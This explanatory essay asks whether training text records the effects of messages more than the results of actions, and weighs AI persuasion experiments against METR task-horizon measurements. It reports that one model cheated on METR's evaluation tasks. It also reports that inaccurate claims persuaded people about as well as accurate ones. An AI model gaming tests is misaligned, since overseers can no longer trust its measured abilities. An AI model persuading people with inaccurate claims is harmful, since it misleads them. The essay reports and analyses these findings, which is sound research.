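# How densely text records the effects of messages compared with the results of actions

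## What does the claim say, and what counts as a recorded consequence?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents, in which the model issues commands to a computer, reads the results and issues more commands. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, such as web pages, books, forum threads and program code. Developers then train it further, in post-training, using chosen examples, human ratings or scored attempts at tasks.

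If language models turn out to be better at persuading people than at getting things done without help, their pretraining text may be one reason. Text contains many messages along with their replies, such as questions with answers, posts with comments, and letters with responses. It seldom records, step by step, what someone did to a machine, a room or a project and what happened to it next. The training data would therefore contain the effects of words far more often than the results of actions. This claim is plausible but nearly untestable when stated so loosely, because almost any story describes someone doing something and something happening.

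### Predicting the reply and predicting the result

Text reaches a model as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually came next. The procedure is the same no matter who or what produced that token. If a document contains a landlord's letter followed by the tenant's answer, the model can do well on the answer only by predicting what this tenant would write back. If a document contains a command typed at a terminal followed by the computer's output, the model has to predict what the command did.

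Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes the same point formally. An interaction can be written as a sequence of a goal, an observation, an action, the next observation, the next action, and so on. A single training method, next-token prediction over that sequence, then teaches a model both the probability of an action given the history and the goal, and the probability of the next observation given the history and the action just taken.

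This holds for pretraining but often fails in the later training of agents, where the data can include an action's result without the model being trained to predict it. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which scores the model only on the agent's own words and commands and uses the computer's output only as context. In the 50,000 terminal sessions used in the paper, that output made up about 45% of the tokens. Models fine-tuned in this way became worse at predicting terminal output than the models they started from.

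### Effects on people and effects on things

A consequence record is a stretch of text that describes a situation, something done in it, and what followed. An advertisement is not a consequence record because it doesn't include what happened after people read it.

A recorded consequence may be a communicative effect, which is what a message makes its recipients understand, feel, believe, say or do. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* calls bringing about such an effect a perlocutionary act, and distinguishes it from two other acts that a speaker can perform with the same sentence. When a man says "Shoot her!", saying those words with that meaning is the locutionary act, and urging somebody to shoot is the illocutionary act. If he persuades the hearer to shoot, he has also performed a perlocutionary act. Convincing, deterring and alarming are perlocutionary acts too. A speaker can warn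 someone by saying "I warn you that", but cannot convince someone just by saying "I convince you that", because convincing depends on how the hearer responds.

Engineers arrived at a similar division. Weaver's exposition of Claude Shannon's information theory, *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), distinguished three levels of problem. Level A concerns how accurately symbols arrive, and Level B how precisely they convey the intended meaning. Level C, which includes persuasion, concerns how effectively the received meaning changes conduct in the desired way. Shannon's mathematics dealt directly with Level A.

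An environmental consequence is what an action does to something other than an audience, such as a physical object, a computer system or a project. The fullest record of such consequences is an action trace, which lists each action and what was observed after it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project by Alibaba's Qwen team to train models that simulate computer environments, stores its data in this form, with a description of the starting state followed by pairs of actions and observations. It trains the models to predict the next observation from the history and the current action, a task called next-state prediction.

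Many real events combine communicative effects with environmental consequences. For example, a roofer agrees to come after reading an email, then mends the roof. The agreement is a communicative effect of the email, and the dry attic is an environmental consequence of the repair.

The claim rests on the fact that a reply to a message is itself text, whereas the result of an action usually is not. When somebody answers a letter, the answer records part of the letter's effect, usually in the same thread or folder as the letter. A shelf's fall from a wall enters the corpus only if a person thinks it worth describing. Computers are an intermediate case, because a program's output is already text, but most of it is lost when the window closes unless somebody saves or posts it.

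*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment about this gap. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is superb at statistics taps the cable and in time learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the remaining islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only fall back on old replies ("Cool idea, great job!"). When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller concluded that no amount of text alone can teach meaning. The claim at issue here is weaker and concerns only how much text records each kind of consequence. The cable carried plenty of replies but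 hardly any reports of how ropes and coconuts behaved. If the islanders had telegraphed the result of every catapult trial, the octopus would at least have had outcomes to learn from.

The asymmetry is easy to overstate, because a reply is only the verbal part of a message's effect and may be a small part of it. Austin observed that the consequences of saying something are not normally further sayings. A persuaded voter votes and a frightened one stays at home, and neither has to tell the speaker. Austin added that a judge who hears what was said can decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts took place, but not which perlocutionary acts were achieved.

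### Three claims in one

With these terms the claim comes apart into three:

1. Pretraining text holds more information about communicative effects than about environmental consequences.
2. Models learn from that information, and so come to predict and produce communicative effects better than environmental ones.
3. This is why their persuasive impact runs ahead of their autonomous competence.

Persuasive impact means the change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, measured against a control group. Autonomous competence means the ability to finish long tasks in a real or simulated environment without human help.

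Any of the three statements can be false while the other two are true. The one about text has critics on both sides. Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Content and Behavior Models to Understand, Simulate, and Optimize Content* that training corpora leave out the effectiveness level. Their example is the Enron archive, some 600,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company. A model can learn from it how people write emails, but the archive does not show who opened them or how long anyone spent reading. They add that web corpora lose the likes, shares and replies that forum posts received. The criticism is fair for clicks, likes and reading times, but weaker for replies, because replies to emails are also emails and a company's archive holds many of them.

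Zhu objects from the other side, arguing that pretraining text contains extensive descriptions of events and actions together with their consequences. That is surely true of novels, accident reports and repair forums. Settling the claim about text therefore requires counting how much of a corpus each kind of record fills, not just pointing out that people write a lot of letters.

Andreas argues that learning to predict text should teach a model about people in particular, because continuing a text well requires inferring something of what its author believes and wants. To test this, he trained a small network to predict 10,000 short documents written by three kinds of imaginary author. One kind believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both. Nothing in the documents named the author's kind, but Andreas could identify it from the network's internal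 state at the fifth token of a document with 98% accuracy. This result about authors is relevant to persuasion because, in an exchange of messages, the author of each reply is the audience of the message before it. A model that infers why somebody replied as they did is therefore inferring how the earlier message affected them.

Zhu also cautions that a model that predicts plausible sequences may not have learned accurately what follows from an action, and that pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of interaction. He is writing about models of environments, but the same caution ought to apply to models of audiences. A model may predict how arguments usually go and still be wrong about how an audience would respond to one that nobody has tried.

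The causal statement is the most open to doubt. It presupposes that models' persuasive abilities are ahead of their autonomous ones, and it must explain that lead better than alternatives such as Beth Barnes's suggestion that persuasion consists of short tasks with quick feedback. Even if text records the effects of messages more densely than the results of actions, and models learn from it as the claim supposes, a lead in persuasion could come from something else.

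### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from trial, error and reward), holds a view that resembles the claim but draws a different distinction. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a model of the world would let its owner predict what will happen, whereas language models predict what a person would say. He argued that language models imitate people, who do have models of the world, but that this imitation does not give the language models one. He contrasted their training examples, which show a situation and what somebody did in it, with experience, which consists of doing something oneself and seeing the result.

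Patel objected that a model, when asked, will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed that it would answer the question, but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantive sense, because an unexpected response would not surprise the model or change it. Patel asked whether next-token prediction wasn't exactly that, since the model guesses what comes next and updates when it is surprised. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action and "not what the world will give them in response to what they do."

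That accurately describes a chatbot in use. It also describes agents whose trainers exclude the computer's output from the loss, since those agents are scored only on their own tokens. It does not describe pretraining, where a model learns to predict the computer's output after a command in a saved terminal session, or the recipient's reply after a letter in saved correspondence. If the model predicts wrongly, its weights change. Patel's argument was therefore the stronger one, at least for the stage of training that the claim is about.

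Sutton is still right that the model did not choose the actions in the records, and that after training its weights no longer change with what happens to it. But these points apply to conversation as much as to physical work such as carpentry. Sutton flatly denied both that models predict replies and that they predict events. He thinks they lack a "transition model", a belief about what will happen if one does a given thing. He meant the term to cover abstract matters, such as how one travels from California to Edmonton, as well as physics, so a belief about how an audience will take a remark would also count. If Sutton is right, text does not properly teach either the effects of messages or the results of actions, and a difference in how densely it records them explains nothing.

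### Four properties of a record

Two corpora with the same number of consequence records could differ greatly in what they can teach. Four properties make most of the difference.

The simplest measure of density is corpus share, the fraction of all training tokens that come from records of a given kind. Agent developers regularly complain that this share is too low for agent traces. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on training a model for command-line work, describes suitable traces as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks and environments. The model's developers responded by building more than a million runnable tasks and recording an agent's attempts at them. Concentration matters as well as scarcity, because a corpus could hold many traces and still cover only a few kinds of work.

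Records also differ in how much detail they give for each step. A trace may give every command and every line of output, or it may say only that somebody repaired the boiler. Austin noticed that people ordinarily name a physical action by its outcome ("he shot the donkey") and hardly ever by the movement of the finger, while for speech they have separate words for the act and its effect, such as "argued" and "convinced". The sentence about the boiler therefore records a result in its verb but omits everything a learner would need to get there. The starting point is also part of the detail. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists installed packages, files and screen contents at the head of each record because the same command gives different output on different machines.

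Recorded consequences can also be inaccurate. A saved terminal session shows what the machine printed, though somebody may have trimmed it. The public traces that the Qwen team gathered were noisy, inconsistent in structure and often incomplete, and the team cleaned them automatically in several stages before use. Replies can mislead because people are polite or mistaken about themselves. In Weaver's classic example, Mr. Y asks whether Mr. X understands him, and Mr. X says "Certainly, I do", which does not prove that he does. "You've convinced me" is no better as evidence of persuasion, particularly when the speaker wants to end the conversation.

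The last property is whether the records show different actions tried in the same situation. Without this variation, a learner cannot separate an action's effect from what would have happened anyway. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), researchers created it by having an agent attempt every task three times, with some randomness in its choices. This produced 2,124 traces in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, and 1,941 in WebArena, a set of mock websites. They kept the failures because a failed attempt shows how a poor action leads to a bad result. Ordinary writing seldom provides this variation. A popular post may draw a thousand replies, but they all respond to the same message. A thread in which ten people try to talk the same person out of a bad decision comes closer.

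### Outcome density

Share and detail pull in opposite directions if replies are common but thin and traces are rare but rich. To weigh one against the other takes a common unit, and Weaver's account of information supplies it. A choice between two equally likely alternatives carries one bit, and a choice among sixteen carries four. When the odds are unequal the amount falls, according to the formula

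H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability of one alternative. A near-certain outcome carries almost nothing, because learning it removes almost no uncertainty. Outcome density is the number of bits about outcomes that a text supplies per token. It is a working measure and not an established statistic, and it leaves out the many bits that go into mere wording.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a message and its reply take up 60 tokens together, and that such messages persuade 10% of their readers. The exchange then provides 0.47 bits about the message's effect if the reply reveals for certain whether the reader was persuaded, and fewer otherwise. Suppose also that each step of an action trace takes 20 tokens and has four equally likely results, so each result provides two bits. Exchanges make up 8% of the corpus in this example, and action traces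 make up 0.05%.

| | Persuasive exchanges | Action traces |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 tokens | 20 tokens per step |
| Information about the outcome | at most 0.47 bits | 2 bits |
| Outcome density | 0.008 bits per token | 0.1 bits per token |
| Share of the corpus | 8% | 0.05% |
| Tokens in every million | 80,000 | 500 |
| Bits about outcomes in every million tokens | about 625 | 50 |

The trace contains about thirteen times as much information per token as the exchange. Exchanges still supply about twelve times as much information in total, because there are 160 times as many tokens of them. The claim therefore depends on exchanges making up much more of the corpus, not on how informative each record is. Defending it on the grounds that conversation is an especially instructive kind of text contradicts the per-token figures.

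Other guesses would change the total considerably. Assuming four equally likely results overstates the information in traces, since most commands do what the person typing them expected. If one result has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, a step carries only 0.24 bits, and the lead of exchanges grows to about a hundredfold. Treating every exchange as an attempt at persuasion likewise overstates the information in exchanges. If only one in twelve were, and the rest were thanks, jokes and requests for directions, the lead in information about persuasion would nearly disappear, though the other eleven would still record communicative effects of some kind. With the densities in the table, traces would match exchanges once they made up about 0.6% of the corpus.

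## Do language models persuade better than they act on their own?

In text conversations with strangers, language models now change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still do worse than people at open-ended work that calls for judgement. Whether they persuade better than they act depends on which conversations and tasks are compared.

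### Contests with human persuaders

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. All four were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans before collecting data.

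In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A persuader's effect is the difference between the average final rating in its group and in the control group, adjusted for initial ratings. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to argue by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in a 2025 study of 19 models, also led by Hackenburg.

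The human persuaders ranged from beginners to champions. The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The selected laypeople were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the proposals they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

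| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's margin over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. Even the highest of the 318 estimates was 4.0 points below the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34%, depending on the group, after talking to a human.

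Coaching helped the debaters little. For eight hours they used a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They came back with longer messages and about half as many factual claims again. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could have been chance. (The last margin in the table compares them with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.)

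Limiting the AI's speed and message length made far more difference. Without these limits, it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their messages to about the debaters' length. The limited AI's margin over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and accurate claims were no more strongly associated with persuasion than inaccurate ones.

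The AI's advantage over champions therefore seems to have come from how much it could write in 15 minutes. This is a real advantage wherever people talk by text, but it is a narrower skill than "persuades better than experts" suggests. Tying with coached champions at their own pace is still a substantial result, since their effect is about twice that of a random layperson.

Moving a slider costs a participant no money, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

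Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

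The participants had also signed up for paid online studies, and they talked to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested, that speech may differ from text, and that the AI may have no advantage over someone the audience already knows and trusts.

### Why an earlier meta-analysis found no difference

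Months earlier, the published evidence had suggested that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between the two from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. The pooled value was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so even the top of the range would be a very small advantage.

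Part of the reason is the age of the models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model in the pool was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. But we can't confirm from the pooled data that newer models persuade better. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for topic and format, the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. They warn that a statistical model with so many adjustments and only 12 data points may be fitting noise.

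The format probably matters more. In seven of the comparisons, participants read one fixed message instead of having a conversation, and in five of those the message was under 200 words long. A writer limited to one short message cannot win by writing five times as many words as an opponent. These comparisons therefore resemble the condition in which Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length, and the result was also a tie. Hölbling and colleagues found that single messages did worse than conversations by 0.49 in the adjusted analysis, but that figure comes from the same overloaded model. When they looked at format alone, the difference was about 0.05 and could have been chance.

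The human opponents differed too. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the earlier conversational experiments as contests with crowd workers, whereas they added champions and professionals. Tougher opponents should have shrunk the AI's margin, which makes the newer result more striking. Differences in what the studies measured may also have added to the confusion. Two of the pooled comparisons, both about vaccination messages, asked participants how effective a message seemed, which can differ from whether it changed their minds.

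The two findings are therefore compatible. Up to early 2025, models wrote about as persuasively as the people researchers compared them with. By late 2025, if not earlier, the leading models persuaded better than experts in live text conversation, as long as nobody slowed the models down.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of autonomous competence is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

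METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of computer tasks, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times. An automatic check decides whether each attempt succeeded. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the probability of success, p, to the task's length, t. The curve can be written as

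ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls each time the length doubles.

A model's horizon depends heavily on the choice of success threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two figures put β at about 0.57, and the resulting curve implies that GPT-5 succeeded on about 87% of tasks that take a person 14 minutes and about 26% of those that take eight hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than the humans METR hired.

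Time horizons have lengthened quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts were far too conservative.

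METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026 and adds tasks much longer than those in the earlier set. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

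The trend is more certain than any single estimate. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

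ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individuals' times differ.

The estimates also depend on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a different set of machine-learning problems and estimates a time horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about six times METR's.

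When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. R&D World reports that the model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

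These doubts are about how far the agents have progressed beyond day-long tasks. There is little doubt that agents can do substantial software work without help.

### Work without an automatic check

METR's original tasks suit agents well because each comes with full instructions and an automatic test of success. Jobs usually involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole and not just by whether it passes a test.

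The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

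The result on philosophical arguments also bears on persuasion, because recognising a good argument and winning somebody over are evidently different skills. A model can excel at persuading people but fall short at judging arguments. This fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as much as accurate ones were. The result also complicates the division between messages and actions. Models are weak at rating essays, which changes nothing in a computer system or a room, but software work, which consists of actions and their results, is among the things they do best.

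Figures from OpenAI and Google point to a similar shortfall in everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares what the two companies have published about their own use of AI with the time horizons expected from METR's trend. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed.

The gap is so wide that it probably reflects a real difference, but its exact size deserves little weight. Ramez Naam extrapolated his expected horizons from an index of scores on other benchmarks, not from METR measurements of the models in question. The tasks also differ, since work inside a company assumes knowledge that METR deliberately leaves out of its tests. Still, the comparison supports the conclusion that a horizon of days on self-contained software problems does not carry over to research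 work as people actually do it.

### Why points and hours do not compare

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in points on a scale of agreement, while METR measures autonomy in hours of human work. There is no way to convert one unit into the other, so a persuasion result of 12.9 points can't be compared with an autonomy result of 12 hours.

Neither unit measures even its own skill on a consistent scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in warmth. METR's data illustrate the problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily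 with length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Points of attitude change are not a uniform measure either. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants whose initial agreement was low and 3.7 points among those who already largely agreed, perhaps because the second group had less room to move.

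Both skills can instead be ranked against human experts, but the ranking depends on the rules of the contest. In persuasion, limiting the AI's writing speed turned its clear win into a tie. METR imposes no such limit on agents, which generally finish the software tasks they complete well ahead of the professionals. If speed counts as part of an AI's skill at persuasion, it should also count in programming. The ranking also depends on which experts are chosen. METR's professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, and METR acknowledges that someone who already knew it would need less time.

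A success rate near 50% also means different things in the two tests. An AI that persuades 48% of opponents is doing remarkably well, because human persuaders managed a third at best. An agent that completes half of the tasks at its horizon is performing only moderately well, because it fails at half of the jobs that METR's paid professionals could typically do.

The conversations in which AI beat experts were also short, lasting a median of 14 minutes, so by METR's measure each was roughly a 14-minute task. According to GPT-5's curve, an agent could already complete most software tasks of that length in August 2025, before the first of the persuasion experiments began. Researchers have tested Claude Opus 4.6 on both persuasion and software tasks. It beat the canvassers in conversations with a median length of ten minutes, and it completed about half of METR's software tasks that take a person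 12 hours.

Comparing a short conversation with a week-long project favors persuasion because the project takes longer and demands more. A fairer comparison would be between the project and a campaign in which the AI chose its audience, got their attention, kept in touch for weeks and had to show a lasting change at the end. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only whether the change lasted. About a seventh of the AI's effect on attitudes remained months after the conversations, which suggests that a large and lasting change would be much harder to achieve.

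### Where a lead can be defended

The case that models persuaded better than they acted on their own is clearest for the years up to early 2025. GPT-3 and GPT-4 family models could write a short message about as persuasive as a person's, although the earliest comparisons slightly favoured the humans. Agents at that time, working alone, were far below human level at almost any extended piece of work. Cotra estimates that software time horizons doubled a little under twice a year between 2019 and 2025. Extrapolating back from GPT-5 at that rate gives a 50% horizon of less than ten minutes in early 2023.

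Since late 2025 the answer has varied by domain. For self-contained software tasks that can be checked automatically, it is hard to argue that models persuade better than they act. Agents complete most short tasks faster than professionals do, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown from a couple of hours to about a week in little more than a year.

The claim that language models persuade better than they act is easier to defend for open-ended work. AI persuades strangers in text conversations better than practised experts do. It does worse than people at designing useful evaluations and judging philosophical arguments, and it appears far less capable on real research tasks inside AI companies than its benchmark results imply. But the conversations are short, while the other work is mostly longer and harder to score, so the comparison is better evidence of a difference between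 these kinds of task than of a difference between persuading and acting.

These measurements don't cover physical work, since METR's tasks take place on computers, and they don't cover persuasion by voice, in person or within an existing relationship. The lead for persuasion that needs explaining is therefore limited. It was wide when agents could hardly use a computer, has shrunk or vanished for software that a program can check, and persists where success depends on judgement.

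## How much training text records replies, and how much records actions and results?

Pages consisting mostly of replies make up about 11% of a large sample of cleaned web text, and pages of instructions make up about 5%. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often text records the effects of messages or the results of actions, so the comparison has to start from these page types and allow for what each contains.

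### Replies and instructions on the web

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) took 1.64 trillion tokens from it, removed junk and duplicates, and sorted the remaining 200 billion tokens into 24 page formats. Comment sections, which include discussion forums such as Reddit, make up 8.3% of these tokens. User reviews add 1.9%, and question-and-answer forums add 0.8%. Tutorials make up 3.6%, customer support pages 0.8%, and documentation, which includes source code, 0.6%.

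A gap of six percentage points looks like good support for the claim that text favors communicative effects. The gap may even understate the difference, because the tutorial format covers recipes, do-it-yourself guides and online lessons, and most of these explain what to do and what should happen, but not what happened when somebody tried it.

Reclassifying user reviews has the opposite effect. A review of a drill is not a reply to a message, and it may well record how the drill performed on a brick wall, which is an environmental consequence. Counting reviews as records of environmental consequences instead of replies narrows the comparison to 9.1% against 6.9%.

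Forum threads can also record the results of actions. Someone on a car forum who writes that a new battery didn't fix the stalling is both answering another person and reporting the result of a repair. Wettig and colleagues also sorted pages by topic, and found that topic and format were nearly independent. Home and hobbies, food, transport, software and hardware together account for 17% of the corpus. If they account for the same share of comment sections, threads on these practical subjects make up about 1.4% of the corpus, more than twice as much as documentation does. Only some of that text will report results, but forums could still be one of the web's larger sources of them.

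Blogs and news are the most uncertain part of this comparison. Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9% of tokens, and news articles make up another 9.0%. Both record responses to messages, such as a quarrel between sisters or anger at a speech, and results of actions, such as a rebuilt porch or a collapsed bridge. Suppose that results of actions fill a quarter of this text and responses to messages a twentieth, which are guesses but not absurd ones. If we also count every token on reply pages as a record of responses and every token on instruction pages as a record of results, the two kinds of record would be almost equal, at about 13% of the corpus each.

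None of the 24 formats is meant for action traces. Terminal sessions and logs probably sit in documentation, in structured data such as tables and data files (2.1%), or in forum posts where somebody pastes an error message. At the outcome densities in the invented example, traces would have to fill about 0.9% of the corpus to contain as many outcomes as reply pages, which fill 11%. That is about 1.5 times the share that all documentation fills, and most documentation is likely to be reference material and code, so traces almost certainly fall short. The claim about text is therefore probably right for step-by-step traces and unsettled for looser accounts of actions and their results.

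### How far to trust the labels

Wettig and colleagues labelled pages with Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. They gave it each page's address and text, along with descriptions of the 24 formats, and asked it to choose the best match. Running this model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to reproduce its labels, first on a million pages that a smaller Llama model had labelled and then on 80,000 that the large one had.

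On test pages, the classifier agreed with the large model 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time on the format where they agreed least. These rates cover only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, so agreement across all pages is probably lower. About 3% of the large model's own answers changed when Wettig and colleagues shuffled the options and examples in its instructions.

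Errors of this size hardly affect the estimate for comment sections, but they could badly distort the estimate for a small format. If the classifier wrongly labeled just 1% of all other text as documentation, documentation's measured share would more than double.

Each page also gets only one label, for its most prominent format, so a news article followed by forty comments counts as either news or a comment section. The HTML that marks where an article ends and its comments begin is gone by this stage. Comment sections and discussion forums share a format because the models that labelled the pages had trouble telling them apart.

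People might not do much better. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which six people labelled 1,150 web pages by subject, format, depth of reasoning and educational level. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Averaged over the four categories, pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54. Each person agreed more closely with two large language models than with the other people. The models may be good at the task, or they may give conventional answers where people give their own opinions.

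### Other counts

A separate project sorted web text by register, the linguistic term for a type of writing suited to a particular purpose. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that 6.5% of its English data was interactive discussion, 1.8% was how-to writing and 18.1% was narrative, which covers news and blogs. Another 23.6% had more than one label. *Register Always Matters* (2025) reports about 314 billion tokens of discussion, 100 billion of how-to writing and 545 billion of narrative in a deduplicated version of the same English data.

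Discussion outweighs instructions by a factor of 3.6 in the percentages and 3.1 in the token counts. The closest comparison in Wettig and colleagues' sample, comment sections and question-and-answer forums against tutorials, gives a ratio of 2.5. Because the two teams used different categories and classifiers, the similar ratios are unlikely to be an accident of labelling. But neither set of categories separates accounts of results from advice on how to get them.

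Hojel and colleagues applied the same 24 formats to a far larger collection of 23.6 billion pages, and allowed a second label where a page fitted two. Their work also helps show how much web text could contain computer traces. In a sample of about 104 million pages, a filter for computing and software subjects kept 7.5% of the pages, including 96.5% of those from well-known programming sites. So roughly one page in thirteen is about computing, the one field where the result of an action is already text, though most of those pages will be advice, product news and manuals.

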